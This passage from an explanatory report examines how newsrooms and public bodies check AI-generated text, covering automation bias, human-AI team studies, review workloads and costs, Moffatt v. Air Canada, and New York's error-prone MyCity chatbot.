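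An AI draft can itself make errors harder to catch, because people who start from somebody else's answer tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. An editor given a finished draft can just check it for anything objectionable instead of deciding what the story is. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a language model's output more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this worry plausible but notes that the studies it found had not tested it directly.

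Deadlines and heavy workloads probably make both problems worse. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time limits among the conditions in which automation bias is more likely. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) found that people correctly judged whether content was true 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% when they were faster. In Beck and colleagues' statistical model, participants who spent longer caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. The simple correlation between total time and accuracy was close to zero. Neither study randomly assigned people to work quickly or slowly, so the slower participants may just have been more careful.

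People also detect a signal less reliably as it becomes rarer and as monitoring goes on, according to research that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises. Automating routine work leaves people with the hardest job, watching for the unexpected, while they lose the practice that would help them do it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) discusses.

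A more accurate model can therefore lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a model makes an error in 10 of every 100 summaries and editors catch 70% of the errors, so three reach readers. A newer model makes an error in only 2 of every 100, and editors, who now rarely see one, catch 40%, so about one reaches readers. Readers see fewer errors, but the editors now remove less than one error per hundred summaries, and the publisher still pays for all hundred checks.

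### Whether people improve on the AI

Human review improves accuracy only if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation (about 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium).

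People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, in which they produced open-ended work such as a text or picture, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19). That gain was based on only 34 results and was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

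The second figure may be good news for newsroom reporters who write with generative AI, because they are using it to create. An editor who approves or rejects a finished draft is making a decision, so the less favourable figure applies to sign-off.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI systems on different tasks.

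| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The researchers' tentative explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

Later trials with language models have mostly followed this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three with doctors. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about treating patients but took longer, and they did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors received its opinion before or after forming their own, but again the combination did not clearly beat the AI alone. These trials strengthen the case that language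 models help experts more than the case that experts improve the models' answers. As models get better, more tasks will fall into the group where adding a person lowered performance. However, the AI in these trials was given the case to work on, whereas a reporter can ring a councillor for information that the model lacks.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Green (2021) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules requiring a human check can do harm when the check does not work. He surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them bills or laws, on human oversight of government algorithms, such as software that advises judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. Washington State, for example, allows its agencies to use facial recognition in certain cases but requires high-impact decisions to be "subject to meaningful human review".

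Policies that require human oversight assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green finds that the vast majority of research suggests they cannot do so reliably. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty tools. Because a human has the last word, an agency can present a controversial algorithm as safe, and it faces less scrutiny over whether it should use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can shift the blame to the official who approved the output.

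Green proposes institutional oversight of government algorithms, rather than banning them or letting them decide alone. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human check works. The public would have to review and approve the case before the agency could start using the algorithm. Green would not allow algorithms that violate fundamental rights, even with a human in charge.

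Article 50(4) is open to the same criticism on a smaller scale, because a text can be published without the label even if the review missed most of its errors.

People oversee some systems quite well, which is a good reply to Green's premise. In the bird experiment, the person raised accuracy from 73% to 90%. Clinicians removed most of the serious errors from notes produced by speech recognition. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Assistance turned 477 wrong diagnoses into correct ones and made 32 worse, and only 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI prediction. Green's premise fits best where the overseer knows less than the algorithm or has nothing independent to check it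 against, as when a judge reads a score predicting what a stranger will do. An editor who can check the text against the minutes of the council meeting is in a stronger position.

A human check can also serve accountability or fairness even if it catches few errors. That only partly answers Green, because he argues that these policies also weaken accountability.

His remedy is harder to apply to the press than his criticism. A benefits office can reasonably ask the public to approve an algorithm, but requiring a newspaper to get approval for its editing tools would come close to requiring a licence to publish. The demand for evidence is easier to apply, since any publisher can test how many errors its own editors catch.

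### Two reviewers and ten errors

A second reader can catch more errors, but how much this helps depends on whether the two readers miss the same ones. Suppose a draft contains ten errors and each reader has a 70% chance of catching any one of them. A single reader misses 10 × 0.3 = 3 errors on average.

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, the chance that both overlook an error is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so on average 0.9 of every ten errors remain. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing new. More generally, if the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both overlook an error is 0.09 + 0.21ρ, where 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7.

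| Arrangement | Chance that an error survives | Average errors left | Chance of an error-free draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 3.0 | 3% |
| Two reviewers, independent misses | 9% | 0.9 | 39% |
| Two reviewers, correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% | 1.95 | 11% |
| Two reviewers, identical misses | 30% | 3.0 | 3% |

The last column assumes that catching one error does not affect the chance of catching another. Even with independent reviewers, a draft with ten errors will usually go out with at least one. The 70% catch rate is optimistic for some work. If each reviewer caught only a third of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, two independent reviewers would miss an average of 4.4 of the ten.

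Two readers are unlikely to miss errors completely independently of each other, because some errors are harder than others for everybody. At the rates in Beck and colleagues' experiment, two participants working separately would both miss a misspelt figure about 3% of the time, but both would miss an error that depended on the rules about 48% of the time. A second reader with the same training helps little with that second kind of error.

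*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows the benefit of combining reviewers who miss different errors, although its reviewers were AI systems. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where he had deleted information. He did not measure false alarms, which would take up an editor's time.

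According to *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), the greatest danger is that people defer to the AI, so their errors become correlated with its own. Two reviewers' errors could also become correlated if the second sees the first one's approval, or if both check a draft by asking the same chatbot. To make them less likely to miss the same errors, an editor could hide the first reviewer's decision from the second, and have one check the draft against its sources while the other reads the sources and lists what the draft should contain.

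### Which aids help

Links to sources are a common aid, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that people may either click on a link to verify the answer or take its presence as a sign of credibility and not check. In its large experiment, people relied less on wrong answers that listed sources, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that checking the sources helped people judge when to rely on the AI but did not eliminate over-reliance.

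Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with citations and had them rate whether each source supported it (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Physicians were more likely to accept the AI's answer when they thought a source supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Those who had started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's correct one in 76.9% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When physicians started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These last groups are small, and the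 researchers did not randomly assign whether a source seemed to support the AI. Still, a plausible citation was often enough to change the minds of physicians who had looked at the sources and formed their own answers first. An editor who opens the link could also be misled, because the source may be wrong or about something slightly different.

Explanations from the AI help less. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Effort also mattered in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where participants rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the right one for each rejection. They let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer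 correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Publishing software that lets an editor approve with one click but requires a written reason for rejection creates the same incentive to approve.

Cognitive forcing asks reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three versions of it failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who do not enjoy demanding thinking. A reporter could apply the idea by noting the main points of the minutes before opening the AI's draft, which might also help them notice what the draft leaves out.

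Prompts that make people think during the task can help too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for a piece of writing. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, although participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful. Warnings have a less consistent effect. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment that warned students that ChatGPT often gets source summaries and complex maths wrong. The students then verified the summaries significantly more often, but not the maths, and some blamed the time limit. Offering a bonus had no measurable effect in Beck and colleagues' study, where the most accurate tenth of participants could earn an extra £0.75, though that may have been too little to be a good test.

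Planted errors can keep reviewers alert for a short while, if the reviewers find out about them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure. When one fault-free task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures wrong for half of their participants, but this had no meaningful effect on how they handled the next seven, perhaps because people who miss an error have no reason to become suspicious. A newsroom using planted errors this way would have to plant them often, quickly tell editors which ones they had missed, and make sure that none reached the website.

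## How newsrooms organise the check

To catch errors in AI text, a newsroom has to decide who reads it, what they compare it with and how much time they get. Most newsrooms publish a rule that a human has the last word but leave those decisions out. Horn (2026), in *Human in the loop*, an inquiry for the German media-criticism site Übermedien, compared the AI guidelines of German media houses and found that they sound almost identical and omit the same details. In January 2026, ARD, ZDF and two other public broadcasters agreed a six-point, two-page joint code in which they promise editorial control. The Berlin daily Tagesspiegel requires the newsroom's final approval for original journalism. Neither document specifies who checks what, when, or against which evidence.

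The German news agency dpa goes further in an internal guide that Horn obtained. The guide lists the tools that staff may use and for what, uses an example to show the steps of a check, and requires the person responsible for the original text to check the AI version too.

Readers cannot see that guide, so a newsroom with a vague public policy may have precise internal rules. Anika Collier Navaroli, a policy expert interviewed in the Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), describes this split between public and internal rules as normal. Many newsrooms have neither. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI, 2026) cites a late 2024 survey in which about 80% of 221 journalists in the Global South said their newsroom had no AI policy.

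Newsroom practice can differ from even a clear rule. Radio Bremen's guidelines have made its editorial teams responsible since 2024 for checking and approving AI-generated content, but Nünning (2026) reports in *Human out of the Loop* that AI alone subtitles the station's regional magazine programme. Vogt reports in *Algorithmus als Ankläger* that the Tagesspiegel suspended its editor-at-large after he admitted having AI write opinion pieces, against the paper's rules.

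### Five ways to arrange a review

A newsroom can organise review in five main ways, and it can combine them.

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who decides | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item read before publication | Every AI text | A reporter or editor, item by item | Reviewers tire and approve by habit |
| Risk tiers | Types of output, ranked by likely harm | Whoever draws up the tiers, then an editor for the higher ones | A harmful error turns up in a "harmless" task |
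| Approved templates | Fixed sentences with gaps for data | An editor, once, when approving the wording | The data are wrong, or the wording does not fit an unusual case |
| Spot checks | A sample of the output | An editor, for the sample only | Most errors lie outside the sample |
| Checks after publication | Published texts, often only those that draw complaints | Whoever monitors the output | People have already read the error |

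VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses the first arrangement, which Trattner (2026) describes in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of the paper's roughly 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. The AI doesn't write the articles, so each check is fairly small. Trattner, an information scientist at the University of Bergen, discloses that VG's owner, Schibsted Media, helps to fund his research centre.

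The second model spares journalists many bad suggestions, so most of what they see is sound, but people watch reliable systems less carefully. The Belgian publisher Mediahuis is testing a much longer chain of this kind. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* describes how separate AI agents choose a story, write it, edit it, check the facts and look for legal problems before a human reviews and publishes it. If the reviewer only tidies the grammar, the story still needs a label under Article 50(4).

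Reviewing all AI-assisted text is already straining newsroom staff. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Almost every newsroom still treated human oversight as its main safeguard. But Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI governance at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said the work fell on middle managers who were already "super packed". At Scroll, an Indian news site, staff grew so tired of reviewing AI-assisted text that management capped the amount they have to check.

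Risk tiers should reduce the checking load by letting editors save careful reading for the output that could do most harm. Large publishers mostly use risk to decide where AI is allowed. The BBC limits AI to specific low-risk tasks and still requires human review (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026, *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*). The Guardian's rules of March 2026 allow limited uses, such as transcribing audio and suggesting picture descriptions for blind readers, with human oversight and explicit permission, according to State of Digital Publishing. At Reuters, a committee chaired by the editor-in-chief meets monthly to test tools against the agency's standards before approving them.

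Tiers are weak because somebody ranks the task before anyone knows the story. In September 2023, VG published an AI summary reporting that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. He had posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the model misread a word, according to Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*. Most editors would have put a summary of a sports feature about a photo shoot in the lowest tier.

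For stories based on repetitive data, an editor can approve a template once and have software insert the figures. The Norwegian daily Adresseavisen was using AI to produce stories from the latest electricity prices by 2023, according to *A decade with AI* (2023), a report by WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. Software that only fills in a template cannot hallucinate, but one bad data feed puts the same mistake into every story. The wording can also fail in a case nobody anticipated. For example, "Power costs 40% more than yesterday" works on most days, but the percentage can't be calculated if yesterday's price was zero.

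Spot checks protect readers very little. Suppose 4 of a day's 200 summaries contain a serious error and an editor reads 20 at random. The sample has about a 35% chance of including any of the four, and the editor removes an average of 0.4 errors a day, even without missing any. Over a month, though, the editor reads 600 summaries and finds about a dozen errors, enough to estimate how often the tool goes wrong and help the newsroom decide whether to keep it. Sampling can also reveal problems that nobody would see in a single text. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that one translation cannot show whether a system favours male pronouns but 10,000 can.

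Checking after publication is sometimes the only choice, as with live subtitles, which have to appear within seconds. But it is a poor safeguard for deaf viewers, who cannot compare a wrong subtitle with the sound. Assigning staff to look after an AI service doesn't solve the problem either. Axel Springer says that about 30 people from its newsrooms look after Upday, its AI news portal, yet Horn reports that Upday copies from other media without naming them, distorts details and takes quotations out of context.

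### Summaries, headlines, translations and drafts

A reviewer needs only the original article to check a summary. The obvious failure is a changed fact, as with Haaland. At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily also owned by Schibsted, the usual problems are clumsy grammar and summaries that leave out what the reporter considers the main point. The newspaper's development editor told Trattner that it almost never sees hallucinations. Omissions are harder to spot than changed facts, because every remaining sentence may be true and someone who has read only the summary won't notice what is missing.

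A headline can be wrong even if every word in it appears in the article. For example, "Mayor took bribes" might summarise a story in which a rival accuses the mayor of taking bribes and the mayor denies it. An editor has to read the whole article to judge whether the headline would mislead someone who reads nothing else, so checking a headline takes longer than its length suggests. Axios lets AI suggest stronger headlines but has reporters edit them, which depends on reporters being at work. According to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, Guardian management allegedly used AI tools to suggest headlines while nearly 500 journalists were on strike in December 2024, though management disputes the details.

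Translations need a reviewer who reads both languages. An editor who reads only the target language can judge fluency, which is what language models are best at, but would miss a mistranslated "not" or a wrong title for a local official. The problem is worst in languages for which models have had little training data. In *African Broadcast Newsrooms Embrace AI But Lack Policies to Govern It*, broadcasters say that models miss the nuance of regional languages and often misunderstand local accents, so editors have to check the output for factual errors and missing local context. A CNTI working group, whose findings appear in Al Jazeera's *سياسات الذكاء الاصطناعي بغرف الأخبار بحاجة إلى موجهات إجرائية*, says that newsroom policies pay too little attention to training staff to spot hidden bias in translation and transcription tools.

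Drafts are the most dangerous of the four because there may be no finished text to compare them with, so the reviewer has to go back to notes, recordings, documents or people. In CJR's guide, an editor at another Wisconsin newsroom recounts that the Wisconsin State Journal fired a journalist after one of her stories included a business, its owner and a quotation that AI had made up. These details would have looked normal to an editor who had never heard of the business. Bloomberg tells its journalists not to use AI to write or edit a story from scratch, Axios publishes no AI-generated text, and Bergens Tidende doesn't currently let AI write its stories.

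Other publishers allow AI drafts. At the Plain Dealer in Cleveland, some reporters file notes and an AI tool writes the article, which runs with a note that staff have reviewed it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*. In a month-long pilot, Business Insider used AI for chief executives' obituaries, politics briefs and lottery jackpots, with human editors overseeing the work, as TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports. Lottery results are easy to check against the official figures, but an obituary contains dozens of facts, and the family is likely to notice mistakes.

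Articles from outside the newsroom can contain invented quotations, just as drafts can. Vogt writes that the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung deleted a guest article by the premier of Thuringia because scholars had never said the words it attributed to them. The trade title Press Gazette runs incoming articles through AI-detection software, and an editor must override any warning before publishing, but detecting AI wording does not show whether a quotation is real.

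### When the checker did the reporting

Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations how long the human check takes. None had measured it, but the development editor at Bergens Tidende gave him estimates. The newspaper's reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day, and AI writes a short version of each. A reporter who knows the story checks the short version in anywhere from a few seconds to two minutes, and an editor then spends another minute or two on it. Writing it by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes. About one AI version in ten needs a fix. Trattner concludes that checking takes little time for the person who did the work, because that person already knows what a correct answer looks like.

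The estimates support him on time. Let *w* be the minutes it takes to write a summary by hand, *c* the minutes it takes to check the AI's, and *p* the share that the reporter has to rewrite completely. The AI saves time if

c + p × w < w.

In the least favourable case for the AI, the check takes two minutes, writing takes three and every faulty version needs a full rewrite. The left side is then 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3 minutes, still less than three. This leaves out the editor's time, assuming an editor would also read a summary that a reporter had written. If the editor's two minutes are extra work, the total rises to 4.3 minutes and the saving disappears in this case, but it remains if writing takes five minutes and the checks are quick.

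If the first checker has not read the article, the check instead takes about 3.8 minutes: two and a half to read 600 words at 240 words a minute, one for the summary and 0.3 for rewrites. That is longer than the three minutes it takes to write a quick summary by hand, and only about a minute less than writing one that takes five. The advantage therefore depends largely on who checks, and also on whether the newspaper would have written the summary anyway. If it would not, even a quick check is additional work, though readers get a summary for it.

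The estimates are much less informative about accuracy. One version in ten needs a fix, or two a day at 20 stories a day, but this counts only the faults that reviewers noticed. If they catch 80% of faults, there are 2.5 a day and one gets through every second day. If they catch only a third, as the doctors with the AI-drafted messages did, there are six a day and four get through. The newspaper would record two fixes a day in both cases. Its editors know of no critical mistake they have published this way, which makes frequent serious errors unlikely, and most of the faults they describe are minor.

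Reporters can also miss errors in summaries of their own articles. They know what they meant, so they may read an ambiguous sentence correctly when a stranger would not. If the article is wrong, the summary will repeat the mistake and the reporter will approve it. To catch such errors, Bergens Tidende has an editor read the summary too. Fjell-Ljom, a small paper in the mountain town of Røros and another of the three organisations, has tried AI on hundreds of stories. Its editors conclude in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026) that a good model is not enough and the newsroom must control the workflow.

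### When the checker did not

A reviewer who had no part in producing a text first has to work out what it should contain. Trattner cites a survey by the software company Workday of 3,200 employees at large companies, who lost nearly 40% of the time AI saved them to rework. In another survey, 1,150 American employees reported spending nearly two hours on each piece of AI work that looked finished but was not. As he notes, these are self-reports about longer documents, and they don't measure the time needed to check a news summary. They fit his explanation, though, since office workers often check material that somebody else has generated.

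Journalism can put a reporter in the same position. Nick Lichtenberg of Fortune, the magazine that published Trattner's article, has written more than 600 AI-assisted stories, according to Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?*. In the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, he argues that journalists should welcome machines that collect raw material for them to check. But when a machine gathers the facts, nobody in the newsroom has done the reporting that made checks quick at Bergens Tidende. Lichtenberg may know his subjects well, but he still has to open the sources. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI governance at Czech Television and took part in the working groups on the EU's Code of Practice, told the Reuters Institute how easy it is to skip that step.

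Horn also points out that using AI can conflict with newsrooms' long-standing four-eyes rule, under which whoever writes a text does not release it. A second journalist asks the author where a fact came from and whether the other side has replied. When one journalist prompts an AI system, reads the result and publishes it, only one person has seen the text. That journalist can put the same questions to the model, but its answers are more generated text, not memories of any research. The exemption in Article 50(4) doesn't require a second reader either. The Swiss publisher Ringier relies on it to run articles written entirely by AI without a label once a journalist has critically reviewed them, according to *Ringier*, an article on the trade site persoenlich.com.

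dpa's rule assigns the check to the person who can do it fastest but, on its own, gives no second view. Handing it to an independent editor supplies that view but costs more, because the editor has to learn the story. For a summary of a finished article, an editor has usually read the story already and the extra cost is small. A draft is different. The reporter has to compare it with the notes, and an editor then has to question the reporter as if a colleague had written it.

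### What 200 stories a day cost

If a newsroom publishes 200 AI-assisted stories a day and spends 15 minutes checking each one, the checks take 50 hours a day. With shifts of seven and a half to eight hours, that requires between six and seven people on duty who do nothing else. At three minutes per story, the checks take ten hours, a little over one shift. The table uses eight-hour shifts and a five-day working week, and ignores holidays and sickness.

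| Minutes per story | Hours a day | Shifts a day | Full-time staff to cover seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 6.25 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The Plain Dealer's whole newsroom has 71 people, so nearly nine checkers would be one in eight of them.

In three minutes, a reviewer can read about 720 words, such as a 600-word article and its 120-word summary. They can compare the two once but have no time to look anything up. That is enough to check a summary carefully, but far too little for a draft by someone who did not do the reporting. In fifteen minutes, a reviewer can read the draft, compare its names, figures and quotations with the notes, and open a source or two, but has little time left for phone calls.

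News also arrives unevenly, which daily averages hide. If half of the 200 stories come in during four busy hours, 15-minute checks require more than six people working at once. Three-minute checks on those stories take five hours in total, so a lone editor finishes an hour late or starts to skim.

VG can check about 200 items a day because journalists across the newsroom share the work and each item is short. A central desk would need a dedicated person for the same job. Sharing the checks makes the time they take harder to see, because no budget line shows the minutes each reporter loses. Ezra Eeman, who leads AI work at WAN-IFRA, says that AI systems in newsrooms often add steps, such as prompting and verification, instead of removing them (Gupta, 2026, *AI at work*). A Reuters Institute survey of 1,004 British journalists in late 2024 suggested that AI had not freed them from routine work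 (Ponsford, 2025, *Gulf between AI journalism hype and concerns at the coalface revealed*).

The Plain Dealer reports a better result. The editor who oversees its AI rewrite desk told CJR that reporters write as many stories a week as before and have an extra day for reporting in the field. She runs the experiment, and her figure for reporters' time leaves out any extra hours that editors spend on the drafts.

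A newsroom can also start from its editors' available time and calculate how many items they can check, as Scroll's cap implies. Two editors working eight hours each have 960 minutes, enough to review 64 AI drafts at 15 minutes each or 320 summaries at three minutes each. If the software produces 100 drafts, the newsroom can hold back 36, hire another editor or cut the check to under ten minutes. Only the shorter check lets it publish all 100 that day without more staff.

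## Public information and chatbots that answer without prior review

A public chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks, and that person reads it seconds later, so staff cannot hold answers for review the way a newsroom can hold drafts until an editor is free. A government or company that runs one has to exercise human oversight earlier, when it decides which questions the chatbot may answer and from which texts, or later, when staff read what it told people.

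### A leaflet, a warning and a chatbot

A town on a river might print a leaflet about preparing for floods, send warnings to residents' phones when the water rises, and run a chatbot on its website. AI could write the text for all three.

The leaflet is easy to review. An engineer and an emergency planner have weeks to check one text for ten thousand households, so even a full day of review takes only about three seconds per household. Government rules on AI-assisted writing suit this kind of text best. In 2024, the British Government Communication Service's policy on generative AI ruled out using it to deliver communications to the public without human oversight. The Canadian federal government's guide from the same period told staff not to treat generated content as authoritative, to check it against trusted sources, and not to use the tools at all if they could not confirm the quality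 of the result. The Canadian wording is more useful to an official reviewing a draft because it tells her what to do and when not to use the tools. The British wording does not specify whether monitoring a chatbot counts as oversight.

A flood warning is also a single text, but the town has only minutes to check it. A late warning can lead to deaths, and a false one can send people onto flooded roads and make them less likely to believe the next. With a template approved months ahead, the duty officer only has to check the place, time and instruction against the river gauge. The European Commission counts the officer's approval as review.

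When a resident asks the chatbot whether she has to leave her ground-floor flat, nobody has written or read the answer before she receives it. Article 50(4) does not cover the answer, since only she can see it. This also means that no neighbour will notice a mistake and ring the town hall, whereas thousands of readers saw the same page of the "Heat Index" supplement and could spot its errors.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

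Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page of the same website that excluded claims made after travel.

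Moffatt bought a flight out for C$794.98 and one back for C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. An Air Canada employee had said by telephone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. After months of emails, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, and in February 2023 the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". It said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but it pointed to the link, and the parties did not settle.

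The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and was made negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss.

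Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a static page or a chat window. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

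He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, or $812.02 in total. The damages should probably have been $10 higher, because the decision puts the price of the two flights at $1,630.36, but the fares it lists add up to $1,640.36.

Lawyers mostly agree on the result but less on how much weight it carries. Business Law Today points out that the decision did not come from a court but takes it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, wrote to fellow academics that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Air Canada also argued its side badly. It did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision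 does not establish that a language model was involved, and the airline relied on contract terms without producing them.

The decision does not settle whether a public office would owe the same duty of care, or how a warning that answers might be wrong would affect a claim. Rivers based the duty on the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer, so a city that gives free information to residents could argue that it owes none. Nothing in the decision suggests that the chat window carried such a warning, and one might make it harder for a future claimant to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

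### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's online services together. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was supposed to help people find out which rules applied to them.

In March 2024, reporters tested New York City's chatbot. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords they could discriminate by source of income. Quartz compared one answer, that landlords do not have to accept tenants on rental assistance, with the city's website, which says such discrimination has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage and said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

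Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the chatbot was still online days later. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. The city's technology office told Engadget (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024) that a disclaimer encouraged users to double-check answers against the links provided. Air Canada had expected something similar of Moffatt. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, knew about the Air Canada case and told a panel, "That can't happen to government," according to a recording quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

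The city improved some of the chatbot's answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions it would take, then extended it to general city services in March 2025. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published that December, describes inconsistent answers. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It could not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered well after the auditors corrected the word order, a problem for people who speak English as a second language. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the result. In the city's own analysis of 48 questions the chatbot should have answered, it failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was.

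The technology office told the auditors that more than 95% of answers were accurate and that about 2.25% drew negative feedback. The auditors found that the office had calculated the accuracy rate as a share of prompts with a recorded answer. As a share of the questions people asked, it was between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The auditors also objected to the 2.25% figure, because 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August (71%) had clicked "thumbs down".

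Both feedback figures come from much the same complaints. Fifty complaints are about 2.3% of the 2,200 questions asked in those months and 71% of the ratings. Neither percentage is an error rate, because people with a complaint may be more likely to leave feedback, while a shop owner who receives a confident wrong answer about tips has no reason to leave any. The city could have learned more by reading the answers. The chatbot received about 35 questions a day over 62 days, so one employee spending three minutes on each could have checked every answer in under two hours a day.

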